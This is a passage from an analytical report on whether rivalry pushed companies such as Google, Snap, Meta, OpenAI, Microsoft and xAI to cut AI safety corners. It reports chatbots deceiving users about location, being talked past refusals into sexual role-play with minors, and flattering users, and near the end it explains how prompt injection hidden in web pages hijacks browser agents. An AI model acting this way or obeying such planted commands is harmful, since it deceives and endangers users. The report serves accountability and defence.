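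In March, reviewers on Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation stating that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled the reviewers. Others told The New York Times that she had edited the evaluation to remove the recommendation against a launch and play down the risks.

Gennai replied that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the reviewers' list. She said it was not the reviewers' job to recommend whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. According to her, she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who had approved a limited launch with stronger protections and disclaimers. Both sides agree that the reviewers identified serious risks and that more senior people decided to launch, but they disagree about whether those people saw the reviewers'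 full objection.

If the reviewers did ask for a delay, the launch meets the definition of corner-cutting, even though Google kept other protections in place. The employees who blame the race with ChatGPT for that decision spoke anonymously, so the link is alleged. Some of their colleagues thought that Google had checked Bard sufficiently and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

Google's history is better evidence of a causal link than any of these statements. The company had known for years that its chatbots could give false or offensive answers, and had held them back. It then released a chatbot less than four months after ChatGPT's success, while staff were still reporting the same kind of fault. Engagement, cost and Google's weak ethics reviews were factors throughout, so they do not easily explain the change.

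Rivalry may not be the only explanation, though, because ChatGPT's popularity also suggested to Google that the public would tolerate a chatbot that made mistakes. In Lieberman and Asaba's terms, Google may have copied both because it had learned what users would accept and to keep level with a competitor. The employees said leaders expected people to forgive the faults of a product called an "experiment", which fits the first motive, while the code red fits the second.

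### Snapchat's My AI

Snap launched My AI on the same day that Zuckerberg announced a group at Meta to develop AI "personas". *Mark Zuckerberg wants A.I. ‘personas’ for your Facebook and Instagram accounts* (Prakash, 2023) described Meta's move as an effort to keep up with ChatGPT. My AI sat at the top of a user's list of chats, above real friends. Snap admitted at the launch that My AI was "prone to hallucination", or making things up, and "can be tricked into saying just about anything". Snap still planned to offer it eventually to all 750 million of Snapchat's monthly users, according to Fortune (2023).

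Testers soon showed that the warning was accurate. In March, The Washington Post published tests in which My AI told a supposed 15-year-old how to hide the smell of alcohol and cannabis. Fast Company Middle East describes another test, in which a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful technology, posed as a child planning to have sex with a 31-year-old. My AI gave advice on setting the mood. The article gives the child's age as 13, while a later lawsuit gives it as 12.

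Snap began using birth dates to tell My AI each user's age so it could adjust its answers. On 19 April, 36 days after the Post published its tests, Snap opened My AI to everyone. Users soon complained that it had misled them about whether it knew their location. Fortune (2023) quoted a researcher who said companies should make clear that a chatbot does not think or understand. The article added that companies may have little commercial reason to do so, because such disclaimers could ruin the illusion of talking to a friend.

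In October 2023, Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, issued a preliminary enforcement notice against Snap. It had provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks of My AI, particularly to children, before launching it. The regulator closed the case in May 2024, after Snap had carried out a more thorough assessment that complied with the law. This assessment came a year after the launch, and Snap did not have to withdraw the product.

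The US Federal Trade Commission referred a complaint about My AI to the Justice Department in January 2025. Plugged In's *My AI* notes that the commission didn't detail its grievances. Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who opposed the referral partly because he thought it conflicted with free speech, became chairman four days later. Public accusations since then have come largely from states.

Utah sued Snap in June 2025. The Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2025) alleges that Snap tested its chatbot, My AI, "for an unusually short time". In Utah's own tests, My AI kept chatting with a user who claimed to be eight, and it told a supposed 15-year-old how to flirt with her teacher. The complaint also alleges My AI collected users' locations even in Ghost Mode, a setting that hides them from friends.

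A month later the state published most of the passages it had blacked out. They quote senior engineering managers at Snap calling the rollout "reckless" because of insufficient testing, according to States Newsroom's *Previously redacted details in Utah’s Snapchat lawsuit are now public* (2025). Without these messages, an outsider could say that My AI was unsafe, but not that Snap's own staff had thought its testing inadequate.

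Snap's launch announcement for My AI warned that it "can be tricked into saying just about anything". Utah officials also disclosed an employee's warning in the same words, in a news release reproduced in Utah Policy's *Majority of Utah’s Snapchat lawsuit unredacted*. That disclosure is less damaging than it sounds, because Snap had hardly concealed the problem. But Snap had launched a product it knew was unreliable and expected users, many of them teenagers, to take care.

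Snap says it has no higher priority than its users' safety, and that it has added protections to My AI since April 2023 and continues to monitor it. It accuses Utah of using the lawsuit to impose age checks after a court blocked a state law that required them. Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat and Its My AI Chatbot* (2026) reports that West Virginia filed a similar suit on 5 November 2026. The state alleges that Snap gave My AI to all users after only a short period of testing. Neither state has yet proved its claims about My AI in court.

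The evidence that Snap cut corners is reasonably strong, if Utah's complaint quotes the engineers fairly, but the evidence that it did so because of a rival is weak. The reason for the quick launch is blacked out in the June version of the complaint. Elsewhere the state accuses Snap of "jumping on" the AI trend, which doesn't point to a particular competitor. The link to ChatGPT is therefore inferred, mainly from the three months between the launches.

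Advertising is a plausible alternative explanation, since it gave Snap a reason to launch My AI quickly even if the company did not fear losing users to ChatGPT. Conversations with a chatbot reveal what people might buy, and Snap needed this information because Apple had made it harder for apps to track their users. Jones (2023) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg is copying Snapchat again* that more than 150 million people had sent My AI over 10 billion messages by the summer of 2023. Snap was already testing sponsored links in the chats, and its quarterly revenue had fallen 4 per cent from a year earlier.

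### Were these only experiments?

Google and Microsoft said they had limited the first releases and built filters to remove hate speech and other obvious harms. Internal tests cannot cover everything that millions of people will ask, and a waiting list lets a company find faults while relatively few people are exposed to them. The known harm was also modest. Bard's advice is not known to have caused a plane crash, and Bing's declarations of love did more to embarrass Microsoft than to harm users.

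This defence is strongest for Bing, whose strangest behaviour appeared in long conversations that Microsoft had not expected people to have with a search engine. The company restricted such conversations ten days after the launch. The defence is weaker for the unreviewed test in India, because people there did not know they were trying an unreleased model and so could not decide to be careful.

Google's staff had found Bard's main fault, confident false answers, before the release. Opening Bard to the public could show how often people ran into this fault, but wasn't needed to discover it. The waiting list reduced the number of people at risk. Calling Bard an "experiment" reduced that number only if users took the word to mean they should check the answers.

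My AI is the hardest of the three to defend as an experiment. According to West Virginia, the subscribers who received it first included thousands of teenagers, and Snap described such early access as a way to "test new features at scale". The trial produced alarming results, but Snap still gave the chatbot to everyone about five weeks after the press reported them. No one can be confident that the harm was small, because a teenager who takes bad advice from a private chat is unlikely to report it.

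## 2023 to 2026: Meta's companion chatbots

While Snap was adding My AI to Snapchat, Meta was planning chatbots with their own personalities. Start-ups had already built a market for companion chatbots, which people use more for friendship or romance than for information. In *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (Hendrix, 2025), Adam Billen of the advocacy group Encode AI points out that young people once had to seek out an app such as Replika, Character.AI or Nomi to find a companion chatbot. Meta, and later Elon Musk's company xAI, put companions into apps that young people were already using.

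### From strict limits to looser ones

Some start-ups offered sexual images and conversation on demand. Meta at first strictly limited racy conversation because its apps served all ages and depended on advertisers, according to The Wall Street Journal. Its product staff hoped people would ask the chatbots for help with holidays, sport and history homework. Most users of the AI personas instead wanted companionship, often with romantic overtones.

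In a 2023 contest at DEF CON, a large hackers' conference, participants tried to make several companies' chatbots misbehave, and Meta's proved well behaved but dull. After Zuckerberg's complaint, Meta exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. It did so despite staff warnings that the exception would let adults have sexual conversations with chatbots posing as minors, and would give minors access to chatbots capable of sexual role-play.

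The contest suggested that rivals' chatbots were more fun, but it gave Meta no reason to launch anything sooner. The new exception was therefore more like the leniency of New York's garages than Google's rush to release Bard.

In autumn 2024, Zuckerberg criticised managers for being slow to make the chatbots more humanlike. He asked why the chatbots couldn't draw on a user's profile, send the first message or join a video call, and why they needed such strict limits. Employees recalled him saying, "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this." At a staff meeting in January 2025, he urged employees not to repeat the mistake of dismissing TikTok-style videos as not social enough.

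Zuckerberg is the only executive in the cases so far who is reported to have linked the fear of missing a platform shift so directly to a complaint about safeguards. But he made the remark about a year after Meta loosened its limits, so it is weak evidence of why the company loosened them in 2023.

By then, Meta employees were objecting in writing. One wrote that nobody yet knew the full effects of these relationships on mental health, and that Meta "should not be testing these capabilities on youth". Another reported that in Meta's safety tests, the chatbot broke its rules within a few prompts, even when a user claimed to be 13.

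Safety staff wanted Meta to stop chatbots from posing as minors and to keep minors away from chatbots capable of sexual role-play. Zuckerberg initially vetoed a proposal to restrict companions to older teenagers. In late 2024, after more senior executives joined the lobbying, he agreed to bar users registered as teenagers from chatbots that other users created. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, stayed open to everyone aged 13 and over.

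The Journal began testing the chatbots in January 2025 and held hundreds of conversations with them. Both Meta AI and many user-created chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with users who said they were minors, and Meta AI did so even with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. It often resisted at first, but the testers could regularly overcome its refusals. Meta called the tests manipulative and unrepresentative of how people use its products, but for teenagers' accounts it built a separate version of Meta AI that refused sexual role-play. Meta had this version ready within months of the first tests, so it probably already had the technology to protect those accounts earlier.

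### The rules Meta wrote down

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, which set out what the chatbots could say. It allowed them to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with a child, give false medical information, and help users make racist arguments.

US Senator Markey, who had asked Meta two years earlier to keep minors away from its chatbots, wrote to Zuckerberg after the report (Markey, 2025). He noted that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had reportedly approved the document. Meta responded to the reporting by saying that the passages about children were an error and that it was changing its policies. A representative also described the offending passages as hypotheticals and not actual policy, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI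 chatbots*.

If so many departments approved the rules, bad engineering cannot fully explain the conversations that the Journal found. But their approval also makes these passages weaker evidence of corner-cutting than the staff warnings about role-play, because the people who should have objected apparently signed off on them. The published passages don't explain why Meta chose these rules, and none of them mentions a competitor.

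The same day, Reuters reported that Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired man with a cognitive impairment, had died after being injured on his way to meet a Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie". The chatbot had insisted that it was a real woman and given him an address. Livia Garofalo, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, told Hendrix that Meta's rules did not explicitly restrict chatbots from claiming to be real or inviting users to meet them.

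Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute thinks Meta rushed out its chatbots to take market share from OpenAI and that the rush encouraged lax rules. Hanna cites no internal evidence for this and is inferring the link to OpenAI.

### The New Mexico documents

In January 2026, internal messages from Meta became public through a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* first reported the messages, and Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026) reprints the report in full. Most of the messages date from early 2024, when, according to Reuters, Meta released the companions.

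In January of that year Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that it was not "advisable or defensible" to market romantic chatbots with underage personas to adults. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block them. According to a message from February, Zuckerberg agreed too, and also wanted to stop companions from having sexually explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers.

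In the summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024, Zuckerberg appears more permissive. He wanted to frame the policy around "choice and non-censorship", and he thought Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed" and let adults have racier conversations. In March one employee wrote that the team had "pushed hard" for a control that would let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the AI group had refused, saying this was Zuckerberg's decision.

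Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, worried that sexual conversation might become teenagers' main use of the companions. He asked in an email whether Meta wanted its products "to be known for" that, and predicted a public backlash.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused New Mexico of cherry-picking documents. He said even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg telling staff to keep explicit chatbots from younger users and to stop adults from creating underage romantic chatbots. Stone's account is a fair reading of the February message. Reuters notes that Zuckerberg wrote none of the cited messages himself, so they are other people's accounts of his views.

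Even so, the Journal found in tests a year later that Meta's chatbots did not reliably stay within the limits Stone described. The March messages are also strong evidence that staff asked for parental controls and didn't get them, which meets the definition of corner-cutting. The table separates the evidence that each safeguard was weakened from the evidence that rivals were a factor.

| Safeguard | What happened | Evidence | Link to a rival |
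|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on explicit content | Meta made an exception for romantic role-play after the 2023 contest | Unnamed sources | Alleged |
| Ban on romantic chatbots posing as minors | Safety staff called for it in January 2024, but such chatbots were still available in 2025 | Internal messages and the Journal's tests | None reported |
| Parental control to turn chatbots off | Meta's AI leaders refused it by March 2024 | Internal messages | None reported |
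| Limiting companions to older teenagers | Zuckerberg vetoed it, then accepted a narrower limit in late 2024 | Unnamed sources; documents also support the later limit | Inferred from his remark about Snapchat and TikTok |

Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025. In January 2026, shortly before the messages became public, it stopped all teenagers from using the characters until a new version with those controls was ready. In October 2026, 31 months after the employee's message about parental controls, it added parental supervision to the separate Meta AI app. According to *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026), parents can see the topics their children ask about but not the conversations.

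### What the jury and the judge decided

In 2023, New Mexico investigators created a social media profile for a fictional 13-year-old, and adults soon sent it sexual messages, according to Gioino's *Meta's threat to quit New Mexico* (2026). The state sued Meta that December over the safety of its apps, before chatbots became part of the case. It won access to chatbot records only in November 2025, three months before the trial, over Meta's objection that there was too little time to produce them, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025).

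On 24 March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law. Jurors sided with prosecutors who said Meta had put profits ahead of safety, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The jury counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) says jurors had to decide how many people under 18 in New Mexico used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of its risks, or would have stayed away if it had. The verdict therefore concerns what Meta told people about its apps. It doesn't establish that Meta weakened its chatbots' limits, or that it did so because of a rival. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) summarizes the claims without mentioning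 chatbots.

After a second trial, held without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, meaning they harmed the community as a whole. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to address the harm. Most of his findings concern recommendations, notifications and contact between adults and children on the two apps, but he also addressed chatbots directly.

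Biedscheid observed that Meta had argued at length that teenagers get around its safety tools, yet "expressed exasperated surprise" that users did not use its chatbots as intended. He considered such misuse entirely foreseeable. His order requires Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexual interactions with its chatbots, and to prevent adults there from using them to simulate such interactions with a minor.

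Elsewhere in the ruling, Biedscheid declined to ban endless scrolling and automatic video play, partly because rivals use them too and a ban on Meta alone could damage its business. He also thought burdensome age checks on Meta alone would send users to other platforms. He made no similar allowance for the chatbots, probably in part because a company loses little legitimate business by refusing sexual conversations with children.

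Meta said it would appeal both the jury's verdict, according to KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M for youth harm abatement* (2026), and the August ruling, according to Chabba's *US: Meta ordered to pay $567 million over harm to children* (2026). No appeal decision had been reported by early December 2026. If Meta posts a bond, the order's five-year compliance period will not run during the appeals.

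Meta also faced a federal trial against 29 state attorneys general, due to open in August according to Fortune (2026). On 26 August it announced a deal with 51 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram*, describes sweeping changes to protect children on Meta's platforms. Meta uses the full title of *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) to call on TikTok and YouTube to join in. A firm that has accepted a costly safeguard has an obvious interest in its rivals accepting it too.

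New Mexico won a further $25 billion penalty in October, but that case concerned Meta's handling of user data. Legal experts think Meta has a strong chance of reducing the sum on appeal (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*).

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into how Meta and six other companies protect children who use companion chatbots, as Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *Zuckerberg's vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*. Osmonbekov credits the pressure with pushing Meta towards parental controls and the January pause, although an inquiry is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

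### Engagement, free expression and stricter rivals

The desire for engagement explains much of what Meta did. People familiar with the decisions told the Journal that Meta loosened its limits to make the chatbots as engaging as possible. But companions were not yet hugely popular with Meta's users, so the immediate gain was probably small. Zuckerberg treated them as a top priority because he believed they were the future of social media. The desire for engagement is hard to separate from the fear of missing a platform shift, since he feared missing a new way of holding people's attention.

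His stated belief in "choice and non-censorship" is less convincing as a full explanation. It could justify letting adults have racier conversations, which the meeting summary says he wanted, but it does not explain why Meta refused to let parents turn the chatbots off, since that control would have given families more choice.

The behaviour of Meta's largest competitors is harder to reconcile with a simple race to the bottom. In April 2025 the Journal found that Meta was alone among its top peers in offering a full range of social interaction, including romantic role-play. The free services of OpenAI and Google appeared stricter about role-play with high-school-age characters. Meta loosened its limits more than it needed to match those companies.

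Meta's chatbot seemed unusually well behaved in the 2023 contest, but less than two years later the company's rules were unusually permissive. The two comparisons measured different things, since the contest tested how easily people could make a chatbot misbehave and the later one mainly looked at what each company allowed. Still, pressure to keep up with OpenAI and Google cannot explain why Meta became more permissive than either of them.

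Clegg predicted a backlash, and Meta's advertisers gave the company another reason to be cautious. Either Zuckerberg expected a smaller backlash than Clegg did, or he thought missing the next shift would hurt Meta more than the backlash would.

### Copying start-ups or trying to lead

Meta was probably both copying rivals' features and cutting safety corners. Start-ups had already offered companions with invented personalities and shown that people wanted romantic conversations with them. Meta's AI Studio, which lets people create their own characters, closely resembles what Character.AI offered, and reporters in 2023 compared Meta's plans to Snapchat's My AI. Meta was imitating features, and the start-ups' permissiveness may also have influenced its view of what users expected. But the published accounts do not describe anyone at Meta citing a particular start-up's rules as the reason for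 changing its own.

Zuckerberg went beyond copying by asking for companions that could use Meta's large store of personal data and start conversations themselves. Meta also paid celebrities as much as seven figures to use their voices. According to the Journal, Meta's AI was slightly behind the best systems, but the company had a sizable advantage in making AI characters part of people's social lives. Zuckerberg's remark about Snapchat and TikTok fits this ambition, since he had copied both late, with Stories and Reels, and wanted to be early this time.

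Meta's success with Reels should have made it less afraid of being late, because it could reach three billion people whenever it launched a product. Spending a few more months on parental controls would probably have done Meta little harm. But Zuckerberg seems to have learned from TikTok that being late is dangerous. Teenagers' access to the AI characters had been paused since January 2026 when he published an essay in August promising an AI agent that would work "24/7 on your behalf" and describing how he used one to bake with his eight-year-old daughter.

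## 2024 to 2026: assistants, image tools and agents

From 2024, other large companies added AI to search engines, operating systems, video apps and web browsers, often after a rival had done something similar. In several of these cases, either the copying or the corner-cutting is doubtful. Some companies also held a product back, which would be unexpected if they were simply racing each other.

### Google's AI Overviews

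On 14 May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above search results for everyone in the United States. Microsoft had put its chatbot into Bing 15 months earlier. Within days people were sharing overviews that recommended eating rocks or using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback* called the launch arguably Google's third significant botched AI product launch, counting Bard as the first.

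Google tested AI Overviews in a public experiment for a year, though, much longer than it had tested Bard. According to 9to5Google (2024), almost any search produced an AI answer at first, and Google seems to have made them less frequent before the launch. Google said in *AI Overviews*, its post explaining the errors, that it had also asked testers to attack the feature, checked it on typical queries and tried it on a share of real searches.

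The post gives a plausible account of what went wrong. The system is built to repeat what the top web results support. Practically nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat, and one of the only pages on the subject was a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. The glue advice came from a joke on a discussion forum. Google made more than a dozen changes within about two weeks, including limits on satire and forum material, so it could probably have set such limits before the launch. *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) found the glue advice still appearing on 12 June, so the changes did not work completely.

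Google also said that fewer than one in 7 million queries produced an overview that broke its content policies. That figure covers harmful or obscene material, so it does not measure how often overviews were inaccurate.

None of these accounts describes Google's staff asking for a longer test or a stricter filter, so corner-cutting is unproven. The link to Microsoft is inferred from the order of the launches, and Google had its own commercial reasons to go ahead. Liz Reid, Google's head of search, said in an Associated Press interview published by KQED that people searched more when they had the overviews, and Google was already preparing to put advertisements in them.

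### OpenAI's GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's event. Critics accuse OpenAI of trying to preempt Google. The evidence of haste is much better here, but GPT-4o was not a copy, so the launch is weak evidence about feature imitation. It is still relevant to whether fear of a rival shortens testing.

In July 2024, The Washington Post described the launch of GPT-4o in an article that the Sun Journal reprinted. OpenAI had recently adopted a protocol for testing whether a model could contribute to catastrophes, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon, and GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply it. Three unnamed people said that staff felt pressure to speed through the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began,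 and testers compressed the tests into one week despite complaints from staff.

A representative of the team responsible confirmed that the tests took a single week but said this was enough time. The team had rehearsed beforehand and lined up evaluators in several cities. In April it had also agreed with Murati, then chief technology officer, that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. Still, the representative recalled the team saying afterwards, "Let's not do it again." A spokeswoman denied that OpenAI had cut corners.

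OpenAI seems to have kept the checks but spent far less time on them, as Hill and Stein's biologists said they would do under pressure. The launch probably meets the definition of corner-cutting because employees objected at the time, but the fallback plan makes it a fairly mild case.

The claim that OpenAI moved up GPT-4o's release to compete with Google comes from lawsuits. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that Altman moved up the deadline to compete with Google and "made proper safety testing impossible". Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman learned Google would present its Gemini model on 14 May, abandoned a plan to release GPT-4o later in the year, and overruled safety staff who wanted more time. The complaint quotes former OpenAI insiders' testimony on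 other matters but cites no source for Altman's motive.

The lawsuits also understate how much testing there was. When Tech Justice Law announced several of them, it claimed that OpenAI had compressed months of safety testing into a week. But OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that more than 100 outside testers worked on versions of the model from early March to late June, starting about ten weeks before the launch and finishing about six weeks after it. OpenAI did not publish the results until 8 August.

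The short tests are even harder to connect to the deaths. The one-week tests looked for catastrophic risks, while the families say GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged them to depend on it. Another month of biological weapons tests would probably not have revealed that. Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died in July 2025. According to her mother's complaint, ChatGPT continued to respond appropriately to her throughout 2024, and the problems began with later updates. OpenAI said it withdrew one of these, released in April 2025, after about a week because it made the model too agreeable. A rushed launch in May 2024 can explain her death only if a longer test would have covered long, emotional conversations and led OpenAI to design the later versions differently.

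The families were still pursuing their claims in a San Francisco court in December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*. Eight state attorneys general had also announced suits against OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the states' accusations resemble those Meta settled in August.

### Microsoft's Recall

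On 20 May 2024 Microsoft introduced Recall, a Windows feature that takes a picture of the screen every few seconds so that users can search for anything they have seen. iMore's *Excited (or worried) about Windows' Recall AI feature?* noted that Mac owners could already get something similar from an app called Rewind. Rewind came out in November 2022, so if Microsoft copied it, the lag was 18 months. But Rewind's annual revenue was only about $707,000 in May 2023, according to Sacra's *Apple vs. Limitless vs. Gong*. Microsoft can hardly have feared losing Windows users to it, and the resemblance alone does not show that Microsoft copied it.

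Recall's searchable record of everything on a user's screen would be very useful to a thief. After security experts objected, Microsoft announced on 7 June that Recall would be off unless the user turned it on, and that its screenshots would stay encrypted until the user signed in. On 13 June, five days before the planned release, Microsoft withdrew Recall from the general launch and said it would first offer the feature to Windows Insiders, volunteers who try out unfinished software. According to Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), the company typically collects Insiders' feedback before a wider release.

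So Microsoft had planned to skip one of its usual steps. Directions on Microsoft (2024), a firm that analyses the company, says Recall had little or no outside testing because Microsoft wanted a surprise for launch day. Siegler quotes a report by The Verge that Microsoft developed Recall in secret, and had found some of the security problems and begun working on changes in the preceding months. If that is right, Microsoft was preparing to release a product that it knew needed more work. Microsoft may have kept Recall secret to surprise competitors or just to get more attention, so the link to a rival is only a weak inference.

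Microsoft released Recall to Windows Insiders on 22 November 2024 (*Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs*, 2024). Other owners of suitable computers could turn it on from April 2025, ten months later than planned. The delay gave users better protection but did not make Recall secure. According to GeekWire (2026), the security researcher Alexander Hagenah showed in 2026 that malicious software with no special privileges could still copy Recall's screenshots as they passed through the computer's memory. Fewer than 10 per cent of Windows 11 computers could run Recall then.

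### Video feeds from Meta and OpenAI

Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) announced a feed of short AI-generated videos in the Meta AI app on 25 September 2025. OpenAI released Sora, an app with a similar feed, five days later. Five days is too short a time to build a video app, so Sora was not a copy of Vibes, though both companies had borrowed the format from TikTok. OpenAI may have hurried the last stage of development because of Meta, but that is a guess based on the dates.

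Unlike Vibes, Sora let people put themselves into videos and decide who else could use their likeness. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* described several safeguards, including filters for harmful content and limits for teenagers. Users were soon making videos of Martin Luther King Jr., Michael Jackson and the children's television host Mister Rogers doing outlandish things. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI cracked down on these only after protests from families' estates and an actors' union.

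In November the consumer group Public Citizen demanded that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2, the model behind the app. Its *Urgent Demand for the Immediate Withdrawal of Sora 2 Video Generation Model* (2025) describes "a consistent and dangerous pattern" of rushing unsafe products to market. The group said OpenAI had wanted to launch ahead of its competitors, but it inferred this motive from outside the company. OpenAI had held back the first version of Sora until after the US elections of November 2024 for fear of disinformation, according to CyberScoop. Competition in AI video had grown by the time Sora 2 launched, but there was also no presidential election that year.

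OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing its Sora app, which had alarmed Hollywood, according to AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). OECD's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora App After Deepfake Harms and Backlash* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the decision to the backlash. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI wanted the resources for more profitable work. The second explanation fits better, because OpenAI also decided to stop selling other developers access to the model, which it could have continued doing after closing the app.

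In February 2026, Meta was testing Vibes as a separate app, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone ‘Vibes’ App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026). This was a clearer case of imitation than Sora itself and came about four months after it. In March, OpenAI announced that it was leaving the market.

### xAI's companions and image editor

In July 2025 xAI added animated companions to its Grok app, including a flirtatious anime character called Ani. Ani could hold sexual conversations, but Apple's store listed the app as suitable for 12-year-olds, so the relevant safeguard was an effective age limit. Character.AI had opened its chatbots to the public almost three years earlier, in September 2022, so a few weeks' work on age checks would have made little difference to xAI's competitive position. Musk had also promoted Grok as less restricted than other chatbots, which explains Ani's permissiveness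 better than haste does.

The image editor did more harm. In December 2025 X, Musk's social network, added a button that let people use Grok to alter pictures that others had posted. Users made sexualised images of women, and of some children, without their consent. In January 2026 the company first limited image editing on X to paying subscribers and then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Other firms had offered AI image editors for months, but xAI chose to put one next to strangers' photographs on a social network. That choice was not obviously copied from anything, so this case is weak evidence about imitation.

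### Browsers that act for the user

In July 2025, the start-up Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI agent that can read pages, click on links and fill in forms. OpenAI launched a similar browser, Atlas, in October. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were also adding agents to browsers.

These products are vulnerable to prompt injection. A language model receives the user's request and the text of a web page as one stream of words, and it cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. An attacker can therefore hide a command in a page, for example in white letters on a white background. When the user asks for a summary of the page, the agent may follow the hidden command instead, open the user's email and send the attacker a password-reset code.

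Researchers at Brave, a rival browser company, publicly demonstrated an attack of this kind on Comet in August 2025. When Atlas came out, OpenAI's head of security acknowledged that nobody had solved the problem, and in December the company wrote that it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. OpenAI did add protections, such as a mode in which the agent cannot access the user's accounts. Anthropic was more cautious and first released its browser agent to 1,000 subscribers. In its tests, the attacks succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time without new defences and 11.2 per cent with them. Anthropic widened access later in 2025.

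Of these cases, Atlas most resembles Facebook Live and Twitter Spaces, because a large company quickly copied a feature that nobody knew how to make safe. The flaw was already public, so OpenAI must have known about it. But a few more weeks of testing would not have fixed it, and managers are not known to have refused any staff request. The safeguard available to OpenAI was a smaller release. Competition from rivals' browsers may be why it didn't choose one, but that link is inferred.

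Companies have since given agents more independence. In October 2026 OpenAI began rolling out Dots, a system of autonomous agents in ChatGPT.

### The cases side by side

The last column grades the link between the weak safeguard and a competitor.

| Feature | Earlier rival product | Imitation lag | Safeguard at issue | Outcome | Causal link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Overviews | Bing's chatbot, February 2023 | 15 months | Limits on satire and forum posts | Google added limits within weeks, but some errors persisted | Inferred |
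| OpenAI's GPT-4o | Not a copy | None | Tests for catastrophic risks, done in one week | OpenAI promised more time in future; lawsuits continue | Alleged |
| Microsoft's Recall | Rewind, November 2022, though copying is doubtful | 18 months to the announcement | Trial with Windows Insiders; encryption | Ten-month delay; security flaws remain | Inferred |
| OpenAI's Sora app | Vibes, five days earlier; not a copy | None | Limits on videos of public figures | OpenAI added limits, then closed the app | Inferred |
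| xAI's companions | Character.AI, September 2022 | 34 months | Age limits on sexual content | Sexual content in an app rated for 12-year-olds | None reported |
| xAI's image editing on X | Other image editors, but none an obvious model | Unclear | Block on sexualised edits of real people | xAI restricted editing after public outrage | None reported |
| OpenAI's Atlas browser | Comet, July 2025 | 3 months | Defence against hidden instructions | Problem unsolved | Inferred |

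The best evidence of shortened safety testing concerns GPT-4o, which was not a copy of a rival's product. The clearest copies are Atlas and xAI's companions, but no one has shown that a rival caused either company to drop a safeguard.

Some companies also favour releasing products early for reasons unrelated to any particular rival. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, criticises testing "in the wild", meaning on the public. It quotes Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi, who said in 2023: "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." A manager who believes this will release an unfinished feature whether or not a competitor has it, although the belief is also convenient for a company that wants to release quickly.

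### Companies that waited

By the logic of the earlier testing game, companies should wait when they have little to lose by being late (a small L) or a lot to lose from a failure (a large c).

Both applied to Microsoft in June 2024. Few people would have replaced a Windows computer because it lacked Recall, so L was small. But c was large, because businesses and governments buy Windows and care a lot about security. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Pulls Back Wide Release of Criticized Windows AI Tool* (2024) noted that the company was already facing scrutiny over the security of its products. On the day of the postponement, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a committee of Congress that security was more important than even the company's work on AI. Releasing Recall five days later would have been very awkward. Microsoft deserves some credit for stopping, but it did so only after outsiders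 objected.

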